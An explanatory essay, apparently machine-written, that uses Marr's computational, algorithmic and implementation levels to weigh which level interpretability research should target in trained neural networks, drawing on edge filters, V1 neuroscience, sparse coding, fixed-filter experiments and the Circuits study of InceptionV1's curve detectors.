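# Which level of description interpretability should target in trained neural networks

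## Marr's three levels and the early stages of brains and networks

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and passes them through successive layers of simple units, also called neurons, to produce an answer such as "beagle". Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the result on. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, adjusting them over a great many examples until the answers are right often enough. Engineers can therefore read every number in the finished network and still not know why it answered "beagle".

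An explanation of part of a trained network can state what problem that part solves, which steps lead from its input to its output, or which weights carry out those steps. All three explanations can be true of the same part. Researchers disagree over which one to look for, and they debate it using terms from an older field, the study of vision in animals and people.

### Marr's levels

The terms come from David Marr, who began as a theorist of the brain and moved to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1970s. He set out his levels of explanation in a book on vision that appeared after his death. Its first chapter, *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982), introduces them with the example of a supermarket cash register.

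The computational level covers what a machine does and why that is the right thing to do. A cash register, for example, adds prices because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and a refund cancels a purchase. These conditions provably define addition, so a register that multiplied prices would be doing the wrong calculation.

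The algorithmic level covers a representation for the input and output, and a procedure that turns one into the other. Cash registers usually work in Arabic numerals, add the last digits first and carry. The same number can be written as 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary or XXXVII in Roman numerals, and a task such as multiplying or checking for a power of ten may be easy in one notation but laborious in another. The implementation level is the physical realisation of the representation and procedure. A child adding with a pencil may follow the same procedure as a cash register built from transistors. Marr also mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that never loses at tic-tac-toe.

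Marr describes the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". In the closing part of *Vision* (1982), he says that the task alone determines the computational theory, while the algorithm depends on both that theory and the hardware that must run it.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, point out that most commentators deal with the "what" of the computational level and neglect the "why". On their reading of Marr, the "why" lies in physical facts about the device's surroundings. A formula that reproduces a unit's output would not yet be a computational account in this sense. The history of Marr's scheme fits their reading. Poggio, who developed it with Marr, recalls that it grew from a study of the fly's visual system, which used levels for cells and circuits, algorithms, and behaviour, and that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour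 with computation.

### Three descriptions of one edge filter

An edge filter is about the simplest example that illustrates all three of Marr's levels, and edge filters make up much of the first layer of a typical image classifier.

The problem in edge detection is to find places where brightness changes sharply. The reason for solving it lies in the physical world, where, as Bechtel and Shagrir note in discussing Marr's theory, sharp changes in reflected light often fall along physical edges, such as the boundaries of objects. But Marr warned that some very important edges don't show up in the intensities at all, and that any textured surface produces many spurious ones.

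The algorithm is a weighted sum over a small patch, followed by a threshold. The study site 1Cademy condenses an example from *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*. The image is 6 pixels high and 8 wide, white (1) at both sides and black (0) in the middle, so every row is 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1. The filter has two weights, 1 and −1. At each position it subtracts a pixel from its left-hand neighbour, which gives 0 1 0 0 0 −1 0. The output is zero where brightness is constant, 1 where white turns to black, and −1 where black turns to white. If the image is turned on its side, the output is zero everywhere, because the filter responds only to vertical edges. The usual next step in a network is a threshold that replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes the second edge from the output. A second filter with the weights reversed would detect that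 edge.

Other algorithms solve the same problem. In Marr's theory of edge detection, early vision takes a second derivative of the smoothed image and marks the points where the result crosses zero. Without smoothing, the second differences of the row above are −1 1 0 0 1 −1. The sign flips at both edges, so this method needs no partner filter. If we know only that a device finds edges, we cannot tell which of these procedures it uses.

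The implementation is the grid of weights itself, which engineers call a kernel. Sliding the kernel across the image and taking the weighted sum at every stop is a convolution:

S(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ K(i, j) · I(x + i, y + j)

Here I is the brightness of a pixel, K is a weight in the kernel and S is the sum at position (x, y). In signal processing, convolution flips the kernel first. *The Convolution Operation* explains that neural networks skip the flip because training would learn the flipped weights anyway. A layer applies many kernels to the same input in parallel. A unit's receptive field is the patch of the image that can influence it. InceptionV1 is a 2014 image classifier whose early layers researchers have studied neuron by neuron. Each kernel in its first layer spans 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, so it has 147 weights.

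"Finds changes of brightness" describes the toy filter exactly but a trained one only roughly, because the trained filter takes in three colours. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) argues that, because a first-layer unit sums red, green and blue intensities, it will probably learn a combination of an edge and certain colours instead of a general notion of an edge.

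Trained edge filters usually resemble a Gabor filter, a striped pattern under a bell-shaped window:

g(x, y) = A · exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + φ)

x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ,  y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

The exponential is the window, and σ sets its width and γ its elongation. The cosine makes the stripes, which repeat at a distance λ, and the angle θ sets their orientation. A scales the whole filter. The phase φ sets where the stripes fall within the window. When φ = 0, a positive stripe sits in the middle and the filter responds best to a bright line. When φ = 90°, one side is positive and the other negative, so the filter responds best to an edge. Adding 180° to φ reverses every sign, which produces the partner filter of the toy example.

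### From the eye to V1, and from pixels to shapes

Gabor filters also appear in brains. In the eye, photoreceptors register the light at each point, and Marr takes this array of intensities as the first representation in human vision. The photoreceptors' signals reach the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. A typical ganglion cell has a circular receptive field with a centre and a surround. Light on one excites the cell and light on the other inhibits it, so the cell responds strongly to contrast between them but only weakly to even illumination. The signals then pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay whose cells have similar circular fields, to the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive them.

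In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered cells in the visual cortex, called simple cells, that respond to an edge or bar of one orientation at one place. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh model a simple cell with a Gabor function and predict its response by convolution, the same operation used in a network's first layer. Complex cells respond to the same pattern wherever it falls within a small region, and the notes attribute this to the pooling of inputs that have each passed a threshold. Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex*, recorded from cats and found that Gabor functions fit most but not all of the spatial receptive fields well.

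InceptionV1 takes pixels directly as input. Its first five layers contain 1,056 units (counting each kernel once, however many positions it is applied to), which researchers have sorted by hand into families with similar responses. The 64 units of the first layer are mostly Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors, somewhat messier than in comparable networks. The Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs of opposite sign. Some of the second layer's 64 units add the outputs of such pairs, so they respond to an edge whichever side is dark, even if its position shifts slightly, much as complex cells do. In the toy example, adding the pair's thresholded outputs gives 0 1 0 0 0 1 0, which marks both edges.

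The 192 units of the third layer combine edges at neighbouring positions. About a quarter of them respond to lines, and a few to corners or tiny curves. The fourth layer (256 units) has units that respond to small circles, to triangles and to the absence of colour. It also has curve detectors, which *Curve Detectors* describes as "a modest step" from Gabor filters. These come up in later arguments more often than any other family of units. The fifth layer (480 units) has detectors for object boundaries, which combine several cues, and even detectors for fur and crude heads. It is debatable whether this layer still counts as an early stage, meaning one that turns raw input into simple general features.

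A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a vertical edge or a curve of a certain orientation. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that carries out an identifiable computation. The pair of opposite Gabor filters and the second-layer unit that sums them form a very small circuit.

Part of the resemblance between convolutional networks and V1 was designed. Ma (2025), in *Neuroscientific Basis for Convolutional Networks*, lists three properties of V1 that inspired the design: its map-like layout, its simple cells and its complex cells. Engineers built local receptive fields into the networks from the start, but the stripes came out of training.

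### Weights, chips and the size of the parts

"Implementation" is ambiguous when the system is a program. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) treat a convolutional network as an algorithm and its hardware as the implementation level, where the questions are about processors, memory and delay. But when they analyse a game-playing agent that contains such a network, they count the network's architecture as part of the agent's implementation. They regard this flexibility as an advantage because it lets an analyst study a system in more or less detail, and they expect readers to disagree with some of their classifications.

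An earlier version of the scheme gave both readings their own level. Marr and Poggio's 1976 memo, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, distinguished four levels and separated the mechanisms an algorithm is committed to from the hardware that realises them. Under that division, the weights of InceptionV1 would be mechanism and the chip would be hardware. From here on, "implementation" means the units and weights, because examining the chip doesn't show what training has produced. The same processor can run an edge filter or a fur detector, and a copy of InceptionV1 on a different processor has the same edge filters.

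The size of the parts is a separate choice. A researcher can describe a network in terms of neurons, circuits or larger modules, or in terms of directions, which are fixed patterns of activity across many neurons. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, call this the level of abstraction and argue that it is "orthogonal" to levels of explanation such as Marr's. The edge filter example supports this. One can take either a single Gabor unit or the small circuit of two Gabor units and their sum as the part, and in both cases ask what problem it solves, by which steps and with which weights.

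Vilas and colleagues complain that researchers often choose the size of the parts out of habit. Some assumed that single neurons would be meaningful because earlier studies had found meaningful ones. Later work suggested that networks store more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. If so, a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, and directions are better parts. Moving from neurons to directions changes the parts but doesn't determine which of Marr's questions the researcher is trying to answer. In practice, though, the choice of parts and the choice of question are connected. Saying that a direction represents a vertical edge is already a claim about representation, which belongs to the algorithmic level, and Vilas and colleagues recommend choosing parts by how well they match the steps of a proposed algorithm.

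### The question in dispute

Early layers are a fair place to test answers to the question of which description interpretability should try to recover from a trained network. They are close to the input, their circuits are only a few layers deep, they contain relatively few units, and in vision they can be compared with the brain.

Marr begins with the problem the system solves, because he thinks the wiring makes sense only to someone who knows what it is for. Others begin with neurons and weights and build upward, because they worry that a theory formed in advance may not describe the network. Advocates of the algorithmic level try to identify representations and processing steps, which two networks may share even when their weights differ. The rest give no level priority. They either use each level to constrain the others or explain the network by the training that produced its weights.

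## The case for starting from the problem being solved

Marr put the computational level first because he held that the calculations behind perception depend more on the problem to be solved than on the hardware that solves it, so an algorithm is easier to understand by studying its problem than by studying its mechanism. He compared trying to understand perception through neurons alone to "trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers".

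Marr develops the comparison in *In Defense of the Approach*, an imagined conversation with a sceptic near the end of *Vision*. People who wanted to fly first copied birds by building flapping wings, which failed to get them off the ground. They made progress once they understood that an aerofoil produces lift in accordance with Bernoulli's equation. That principle applies to both birds and the Boeing 747, but not to gnats, which stay up by treading turbulent air. It also gives researchers some idea of what to look for when they study a feather.

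Marr was answering the physiologist Horace Barlow, who had proposed that describing what single nerve cells do and how they affect one another is enough to understand the nervous system. Marr's counterexample from computing is the fast Fourier transform, a quick method for splitting a signal into frequencies. Nobody could work out what it does by following the transistors of the IBM 370 that runs it. His example from vision is stereopsis, the perception of depth from the two eyes' slightly different views. Several researchers had built network models of stereopsis without first stating the problem precisely, and by Marr's account almost all of them computed the wrong thing.

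The argument claims that nobody fully understands a feather, or a filter in a neural network, without knowing what it is for, and that researchers should work out this purpose before they examine the parts. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Someone who accepts Marr's view of explanation may still prefer to examine the parts first.

### An edge detector derived from its task

Marr and Ellen Hildreth's 1980 theory of edge detection shows how a filter can be derived from the problem it solves. Brightness in a scene changes at many scales, from the weave of a fabric to the soft border of a shadow, so a detector needs filters of several sizes. The physical causes of these changes have definite locations, so each filter should blur the image as little as its scale allows. The Gaussian, or bell curve, is the best compromise because no other smoothing function is as compact in space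 and spatial frequency at the same time.

Where smoothed brightness changes fastest, its first derivative peaks and its second derivative passes through zero. Marr and Hildreth used the Laplacian, ∇² = ∂²/∂x² + ∂²/∂y², which adds the second derivatives along two perpendicular axes. Its value stays the same however the axes are turned, so one filter can serve edges of every orientation. Smoothing and differentiating then amount to a single convolution with the Laplacian of a Gaussian:

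∇²G(x, y) = (1 / πσ⁴) · (r² / 2σ² − 1) · exp(−r² / 2σ²),  where r² = x² + y²

The standard deviation σ sets the amount of smoothing. The filter has a negative disc in the middle and a positive ring around it, much like the centre and surround of a retinal ganglion cell.

A step in one dimension shows what the filter does. Let brightness be 0 to the left of x = 0 and h to the right. Convolving the step with a Gaussian G turns it into a smooth ramp whose slope at each point is h · G(x). Differentiating once more gives the response:

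R(x) = h · G′(x) = −(h x / σ²) · G(x),  where G(x) = exp(−x² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

So the response to a step is the derivative of a Gaussian multiplied by the height of the step, h. It is zero at x = 0, where the edge is. Its own derivative, h · (x²/σ⁴ − 1/σ²) · G(x), is zero at x = ±σ. The response therefore peaks at about 0.24h/σ² one standard deviation to the dark side of the edge, and reaches its minimum of about −0.24h/σ² one standard deviation to the bright side. Doubling h doubles both extremes without moving the zero crossing. Far from the edge the response fades towards zero but keeps its sign, so a detector has to look for changes of sign and not just small values. If another edge lies within a few standard deviations, the two responses overlap and the crossings can shift, which is one reason to compare filters of different sizes.

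Marr regarded this convolution and its rate of change over time as "a precise specification" of what the retina does from a computational point of view. He printed the formula beside a cross-section of a retina and the circuit diagram of a silicon chip that performs the same convolution, and said all three were similar at the most general level of description. He conceded that a retinal physiologist would still want to know how the retina computes it.

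For the next stage, Marr proposed that the simple cells of V1 detect zero-crossings. He complained that his colleagues had treated these cells as both linear filters and feature detectors. A linear filter only takes a measurement. A centre-surround cell that responds to a blob also responds to a line, an edge or two blobs, so its output needs further processing before one can conclude that a blob is present. The same complaint applies to trained networks. Calling a unit of InceptionV1 a curve detector asserts that its activity means a curve is present, and a strong response to curves would not be enough to justify that.

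The theory has had mixed success. Neuroscientists still model ganglion cells with a difference of two Gaussians, which closely resembles Marr's filter. But the first layer of InceptionV1 consists largely of oriented Gabor filters, not round Laplacians. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful*, also lists zero-crossings among the dead ends of computer vision. Marr and Hildreth stated the problem reasonably, but it led them to an algorithm that the network did not learn.

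### Filters from the statistics of natural images

Efficient coding is a different theory of what early vision is for. In this theory, early sensory neurons convey as much information as possible about natural stimuli, given biological limits. It is a computational theory in Marr's sense.

In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, turned the idea into a learning procedure. They treat a small patch of an image, I(x, y), as a weighted sum of basis functions φᵢ. Each basis function is a little picture the size of the patch, and its coefficient aᵢ gives the amount of it in the sum. The procedure looks for the basis functions and coefficients that minimise

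E = Σₓᵧ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on active coefficients, where S is a function such as |a| or log(1 + a²) and λ weights the penalty against the error. One coefficient of 1 has the same sum of squares as four coefficients of 0.5, but with S(a) = |a|, S sums to 1 for the single coefficient and 2 for the four. The procedure therefore favours a sparse code, in which each patch uses only a few of the basis functions.

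Learning alternates between two steps. For each patch, the procedure holds the basis functions fixed and finds the coefficients that minimize E. It then adjusts the basis functions slightly to reduce the average remaining error over many patches. It also limits the size of the basis functions, because otherwise they could grow while the coefficients shrank, avoiding the penalty.

Natural images are full of short stretches of edge. Representing one with single pixels takes many coefficients, and so does representing it with waves that span the whole patch. A basis function shaped like a piece of edge, at the right place and angle, can represent most of it with one coefficient. Over training on many patches, the basis functions become localised, oriented stripes of various widths, like the receptive fields of simple cells in V1. They are learned from the images alone, without labels, a classification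 task or brain recordings.

The follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), focuses on codes with more basis functions than input dimensions. Sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers now apply to the activations of trained networks, minimise a quantity very similar to the one minimised in sparse coding.

The sparseness penalty affects which patterns are found. Principal component analysis has no such penalty and finds the few patterns that reproduce a set of images with the least squared error. Olshausen and Field (1996) show that the principal components of 8-by-8-pixel patches are not localised, so they don't provide a full set of receptive fields like those of simple cells.

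Most work on efficient coding has dealt with the retina and V1. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026) extended it to an 11-layer network. Each layer applies fixed wavelets, oriented filters much like Gabor filters, and then mixes the resulting channels. Principal component analysis sets the mixing weights one layer at a time, so that each layer keeps the combinations that vary most across natural images. Training uses no labels or backpropagation.

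Passi and colleagues then tested whether people could recognise what the channels in the last layer respond to. Each trial showed one group of images that had activated a channel strongly and another that had activated it weakly. Participants chose which of the two a third group most resembled, where the third group's images had also all activated the channel either strongly or weakly. They were correct 87% of the time after the network had learned from 10,000 images, compared with 68% for an untrained copy and 96% for a conventional classifier trained on the full ImageNet collection of more than a million labelled photographs. When the researchers applied principal component analysis to the last layer only, accuracy fell to 60%, so the last layer depended on what the earlier layers had learned. The experiment shows how far a simple statistical goal can go in combining edges, but because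 the edge filters were present from the start, it doesn't explain their origin, which Olshausen and Field address.

### Replacing learned layers with a formula

If a formula captures what an early layer does, engineers should be able to replace the layer's learned weights with the formula and lose little accuracy. Sarwar, Panda and Roy (2017), in *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this to save energy during training. Their small network for reading handwritten digits had two convolutional layers and was 99.09% accurate when it learned all its weights. With six fixed Gabor filters in the first layer, spaced 30 degrees apart, it lost 0.62 percentage points. With fixed Gabor filters in both layers, it lost 5.85 points, which is a lot on such an easy task.

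Imamura and Arizumi (2021), in *Gabor Filter Incorporated CNN for Compression*, forced the first-layer filters to keep a Gabor shape but let training choose the orientation, width, position and other settings. Eight numbers replaced the 49 weights in each 7-by-7 kernel. On a set of small colour photographs, the classifier VGG-16 reached 93.1% accuracy, against 93.3% with unrestricted filters of the same size.

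In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues built VOneNets by replacing the first block of three ImageNet classifiers with a fixed model of V1. Its Gabor filters follow the distributions of orientation, size and stripe width that physiologists have measured in primates. Nonlinear steps modelled on simple and complex cells come next, followed by random noise like that of real neurons. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed "largely intact", and the networks coped better with corrupted images and with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image calculated to cause an error. Dapello and colleagues found that the noise played a large part in resisting attacks, so the filters don't explain all of the improvement.

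The Gabor filters' settings matter too. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) reports that drawing the settings from uniform distributions, instead of the measured ones, lowered robustness to corrupted images by 8.72% in relative terms. Calling something a "Gabor filter" identifies only its family of shapes, which leaves out information that the network can use.

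In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) placed a model of the retina, built from differences of Gaussians, in front of the V1 model. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the combined networks kept 96 to 97% of the original accuracy on clean images, and their accuracy on corrupted images rose by a relative 18 to 21%. Fixed filters of this kind also have some support from physiology. According to *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026), handcrafted oriented filters predict the responses in one V1 data set substantially better than learned models do.

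Making a network's front end biologically realistic doesn't make its later layers realistic too. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) examines the path that a network's activity traces as it processes successive video frames. In one VOneNet, the path grows straighter up to the V1 stage, then bends sharply where noise is added and doesn't regain its straightness in later layers.

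*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) makes a more ambitious substitution, one that extends well beyond the first layer. It builds on scale-space theory, which specifies how a vision system should behave when images shift, change size or undergo other transformations. From these requirements, the theory derives Gaussians and their derivatives as the right filters for a first layer. Marr reasoned similarly about the cash register, using shoppers' expectations to define addition.

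Lindeberg and colleagues tested ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, which separates two operations that an ordinary convolution merges. Its depthwise filters work across space within a single channel, then a mixing step combines the channels at each point. They replaced all 6,624 depthwise filters with eight fixed shapes. Nearly two thirds of the filters became Gaussian blobs, and the others became first derivatives or a sharpening filter, which subtracts a Laplacian of a Gaussian from the image. They froze these filters and trained the rest of the network. It reached 82.54% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.79% with learned filters.

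The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that the formulas reproduce the original network. When the researchers put them into a finished network without further training, accuracy was only 65.7%, so the other weights have to adjust. They also chose where each shape went by looking at a trained network, and the first layer, which divides the image into patches, kept its learned weights.

Fixed filters worked throughout this large network but failed in the second layer of the digit reader, probably because only the large network could learn how to combine the filters' outputs. Sarwar and colleagues applied the same 12 filters to every output of the first layer, so the second layer had no freedom in how it combined those outputs, while ConvNeXt could still learn its combinations. If so, general facts about images may determine the spatial shape of the filters, while much of what a network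 learns about its own task lies in how it combines them. A curve detector in InceptionV1, for example, has to combine edges of different orientations at different places, and a bank of fixed filters doesn't determine which edges to combine.

The Gabor function itself gives no reason for the shape of an edge filter. Sparse coding and scale-space theory supply reasons.

### The training objective as the problem

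Researchers don't have to guess from scratch what problem a trained network solves, because its developers wrote down an objective. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for the computational level on this fact. A language model's main training objective is next-token prediction, which means assigning probabilities to the next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. People understand this objective much better than the behaviour it produces, so Ku and colleagues reason from the objective to the behaviour.

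One consequence is that a model should do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability should not matter. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in writing. It decoded messages in a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when they were likely sentences and 13% when they were unlikely strings of words. Newer models may not make the same mistakes, but the pattern still supports the argument because it follows from analyzing the training objective, without inspecting the weights.

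Ku and colleagues also compare models with ideal solutions. Probability theory requires that P(A) + P(not A) = 1, and that P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). GPT-4's probability judgments systematically broke such rules, much as people's do. Language models also share the human tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is agreeable. Departures from the ideal give researchers something specific to explain at another level. Ku and colleagues caution, however, that a failure may come from the wording of a question rather than a missing ability.

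Starting from the problem can also guide a search inside the network. To predict well, a model needs a summary of the preceding text that keeps everything relevant to what comes next, which statisticians call a predictive sufficient statistic. For repeated tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the summary needs only the numbers of heads and tails, not their order. For some kinds of data, the ideal summary is a probability for each hypothesis about the process that generates the data. A researcher who has worked out the ideal summary knows what information to look for in the activations, though not which units or directions carry it.

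### Whose problem is it?

The training objective applies to the whole network, but interpretability researchers usually want to explain a part of it. InceptionV1's objective rewarded correct labels for photographs and did not include detecting edges or curves. For chat models, even the overall objective is hard to state, because developers train them further, for instance on people's preferences between answers.

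Defenders of the computational level can reply that each stage has its own problem to solve. Marr worked this way, dividing vision into modules such as stereopsis and looking for a separate theory of each. Efficient coding likewise gives the earliest stages a goal that does not involve labels. The reply is sound, but it gives up some of the advantage that Ku and colleagues claim, because only the objective of the whole network is on record. A researcher who says that the goal of InceptionV1's first layer is a sparse code is offering a hypothesis, since the network was not trained to produce one.

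Researchers also cannot infer the goal from the filters alone, because different goals can produce similar filters. Sparse coding, training on labelled photographs, and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent causes of the data, all produce oriented, localised filters. Principal component analysis comes close under some conditions. Passi and colleagues cite earlier work that viewed patches of natural images through a Gaussian window and found that groups of principal components together spanned Gabor-like filters.

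A supporter of Marr's programme may welcome this agreement. Edges are everywhere in natural images, whatever a visual system does with them later, and this shared fact about the environment is the kind of "why" that Marr wanted. I accept it as an explanation of why so many systems contain edge filters.

 It works less well as an explanation of one particular network, because it doesn't say what that network uses its edge filters for.

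### Problems without a short theory

Marr accepted that his method has limits. In his 1977 essay *Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View*, he distinguished two types of theory. A Type 1 theory states what a system computes and why, separately from any algorithm. The Fourier transform has such a theory, because its definition holds whichever method a machine uses to calculate it. Only a Type 2 theory is available when many processes act at once and no description is simpler than their interaction. Marr suggested that protein folding might be like this. He also saw that failing to find a Type 1 theory doesn't prove that there isn't one, so researchers can't easily tell which situation they are in.

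A network with millions of trained weights could well be a Type 2 system as a whole and still contain parts that have a compact theory. Edge filters are good candidates. The detectors for fur and crude heads in InceptionV1's fifth layer are less promising, because it is hard to see what short list of requirements would lead to them.

Even where a good theory of the problem exists, the system may not follow it. Marr's example is recovering an object's shape from its shading. Berthold Horn had derived equations for this, but Marr doubted that neural networks could easily solve them, and he thought people might rely on cruder assumptions that often fail. He still thought the full theory was useful background for discovering which "poor man's version" people use. Ku and colleagues similarly compare a language model's probability judgments with ideal ones to study where the model departs from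 them.

### Pillow's case against the top level

Pillow, a Princeton neuroscientist who once taught Marr's levels with enthusiasm, wrote his article for a debate against Máté Lengyel. He agrees that starting from the problem can work when the problem is easy. For example, an animal can locate a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear. Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit of delay lines for this in 1948, long before physiologists had evidence that such circuits exist.

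Pillow argues that object recognition is different because nobody can usefully state the problem in advance. Systems that learn from large data sets have overtaken those built on a computational theory, including Marr's own. Pillow adds that neuroscientists made several basic discoveries, including grid cells, by collecting data that no theory of the task had led them to expect. Grid cells fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves.

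He also doubts that the levels can be separated in a brain as they can in a digital computer, where a programmer can choose a sorting algorithm without thinking about the chip. In deep learning, the architecture and the learning rule often determine what a network can compute. He finds the classification arbitrary because one could assign a recurrent neural network, whose units feed back into one another, to any of the three levels, and because others have proposed schemes with two, four or seven levels.

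These objections weaken Marr's advice about the order of research more than his view of explanation. Zero-crossings failed as a basis for computer vision, but that doesn't make a filter's purpose irrelevant, and Pillow himself wants neuroscientists to keep seeking a computational understanding of the brain. The history of edge filters supports Pillow on the order of research. Hubel and Wiesel found oriented cells with electrodes in the late 1950s. Marr and Hildreth's theory followed about two decades later and sparse coding almost four, so both explained cells that physiologists already knew about.

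## The case for starting from neurons and weights

Some interpretability researchers want to study artificial networks in the order that Hubel and Wiesel followed with the brain, examining the parts first and working out their purpose afterwards. In 2020 the online journal Distill began publishing Circuits, a series of short articles that took this approach. A core team at OpenAI and its collaborators planned to go through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, since its roughly 10,000 distinct neurons were few enough for a group to attempt. Distill presented the articles as early-stage exploratory research and invited experts from neighbouring fields to criticise them.

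In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) first finds out what every neuron responds to, then makes sense of the weights between them. The neurons come first because a weight is only a number until one knows what the units at both ends do. First-layer weights are the exception because they connect to pixels, so anyone can print them as a small picture and see the stripes. By Olah's count, the team understood about 3,000 of the neurons quite well in 2020, with roughly 80% coverage of the early layers.

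### Features, circuits and universality

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) compares the programme to early work with microscopes, which gave biologists a new object of study, the cell. The paper makes three claims, which it calls speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of a neural network. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, and that researchers can study both rigorously. The third, called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. The paper defines a feature as a direction, but most of the directions it examines are single neurons.

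Many researchers doubted the first claim. Some argued that image classifiers rely mainly on texture or on patterns too faint for people to see, and that neurons which seem meaningful usually detect something else. For instance, a neuron that seems to detect dog heads might respond only to a fur texture that tends to occur on heads.

Olah and colleagues call their evidence for universality anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in three other well-known classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and some of the same low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet's objects. If universality is false, researchers can still study circuits, but they will have to start again with each important network.

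Olah later described the aim as studying models "without a priori theories", a phrase that Vilas and colleagues quote. The worry is that people who look for a particular thing will find it even if the network doesn't use it. One automated method matches each unit to the closest item in a fixed list of concepts. It matched a unit in InceptionV1's fifth layer to cats, though the unit appears to respond to whiskers that point left. A fixed list also leaves out patterns nobody thought to include. For example, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports fifteen fourth-layer units that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other.

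Knowing what task a network performs doesn't tell us how it performs it. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1, which has to recognise dogs, keeps separate pathways over three layers for heads facing left and heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later unit responds to heads facing either way. They learned this from the weights, and were somewhat surprised that training had produced it, since the network could have checked for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

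### Families of units

The units in each early-layer family detect variations of the same thing, usually at different orientations or in different colours. The researchers placed a unit in a family by looking at the images that activated it, the earlier units that fed into it and the later units that used it. They spent months on a few units and minutes on many others. They describe the families as ad hoc and suspect that some are real groupings while others are merely convenient. They defend the approach by pointing out that biologists classified species long before genetics or the theory of evolution could explain the classification.

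Grouping units into families makes the weights easier to interpret. For example, the fourth-layer unit that responds to the absence of colour has large weights that are almost all negative and come from units that detect colours, so it computes roughly NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …). This interpretation depends on knowing what the earlier units detect.

### Ten units that respond to curves

InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four successive layers. Olah and colleagues studied the ten in the fifth layer most closely. These units respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the units detect curves, and four of the arguments concern only what excites the units.

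One argument uses feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image step by step to raise a chosen unit's activation. For units thought to detect curves, it always produced curves, even when the researchers rewarded it for producing varied images. Because the program adds only what raises the activation, this is evidence that curves cause the units to activate, not just that the two are correlated. But the method only shows what activates a unit most strongly, and something quite different might activate it more weakly.

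The researchers therefore sampled photographs across the whole range of activation, concentrating on unit 379, which is active in about 11% of cases. The photographs that activated it most contained curves at its preferred orientation. Curves that were too flat or slightly turned produced weaker responses, and sums near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs. Curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation produced the most negative sums.

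Many of the most exciting photographs showed clocks, so the unit could in principle have been a clock detector. The researchers could check this because a unit's total before the threshold is a plain sum:

z = b + Σₖ Σₚ wₖ(p) · aₖ(p)

Here aₖ(p) is the activation of unit k of the previous layer at position p, wₖ(p) is the weight on it, and b is a constant. Each product wₖ(p) · aₖ(p) is the exact contribution of one earlier unit at one position. When the researchers turned these contributions back into pictures, they saw curves, not other parts of a clock.

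Nick Cammarata then labelled more than 800 photographs by hand as curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image or opposing curve, without seeing the activations. His labels matched strong activations well. The match was less clear for weak activations, because strong responses are very rare and most of the images he labelled as curves excited the unit weakly or not at all. The researchers attribute this partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. They also weighted each image by how strongly it excited the unit, since a strong response affects later layers more. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output. This is the least convincing number in the case because, although many of the remaining images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed, other causes could account for some of the output.

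Rotating the images gives cleaner results. The researchers took photographs that excited one detector and turned them gradually. The detector's response fell along a bell-shaped curve while the detector for the next orientation became active. Together, the ten units cover most of the full circle of orientations, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. Units that respond to curves at two different orientations partly fill the gaps, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) reports further curve features there, found with a sparse autoencoder.

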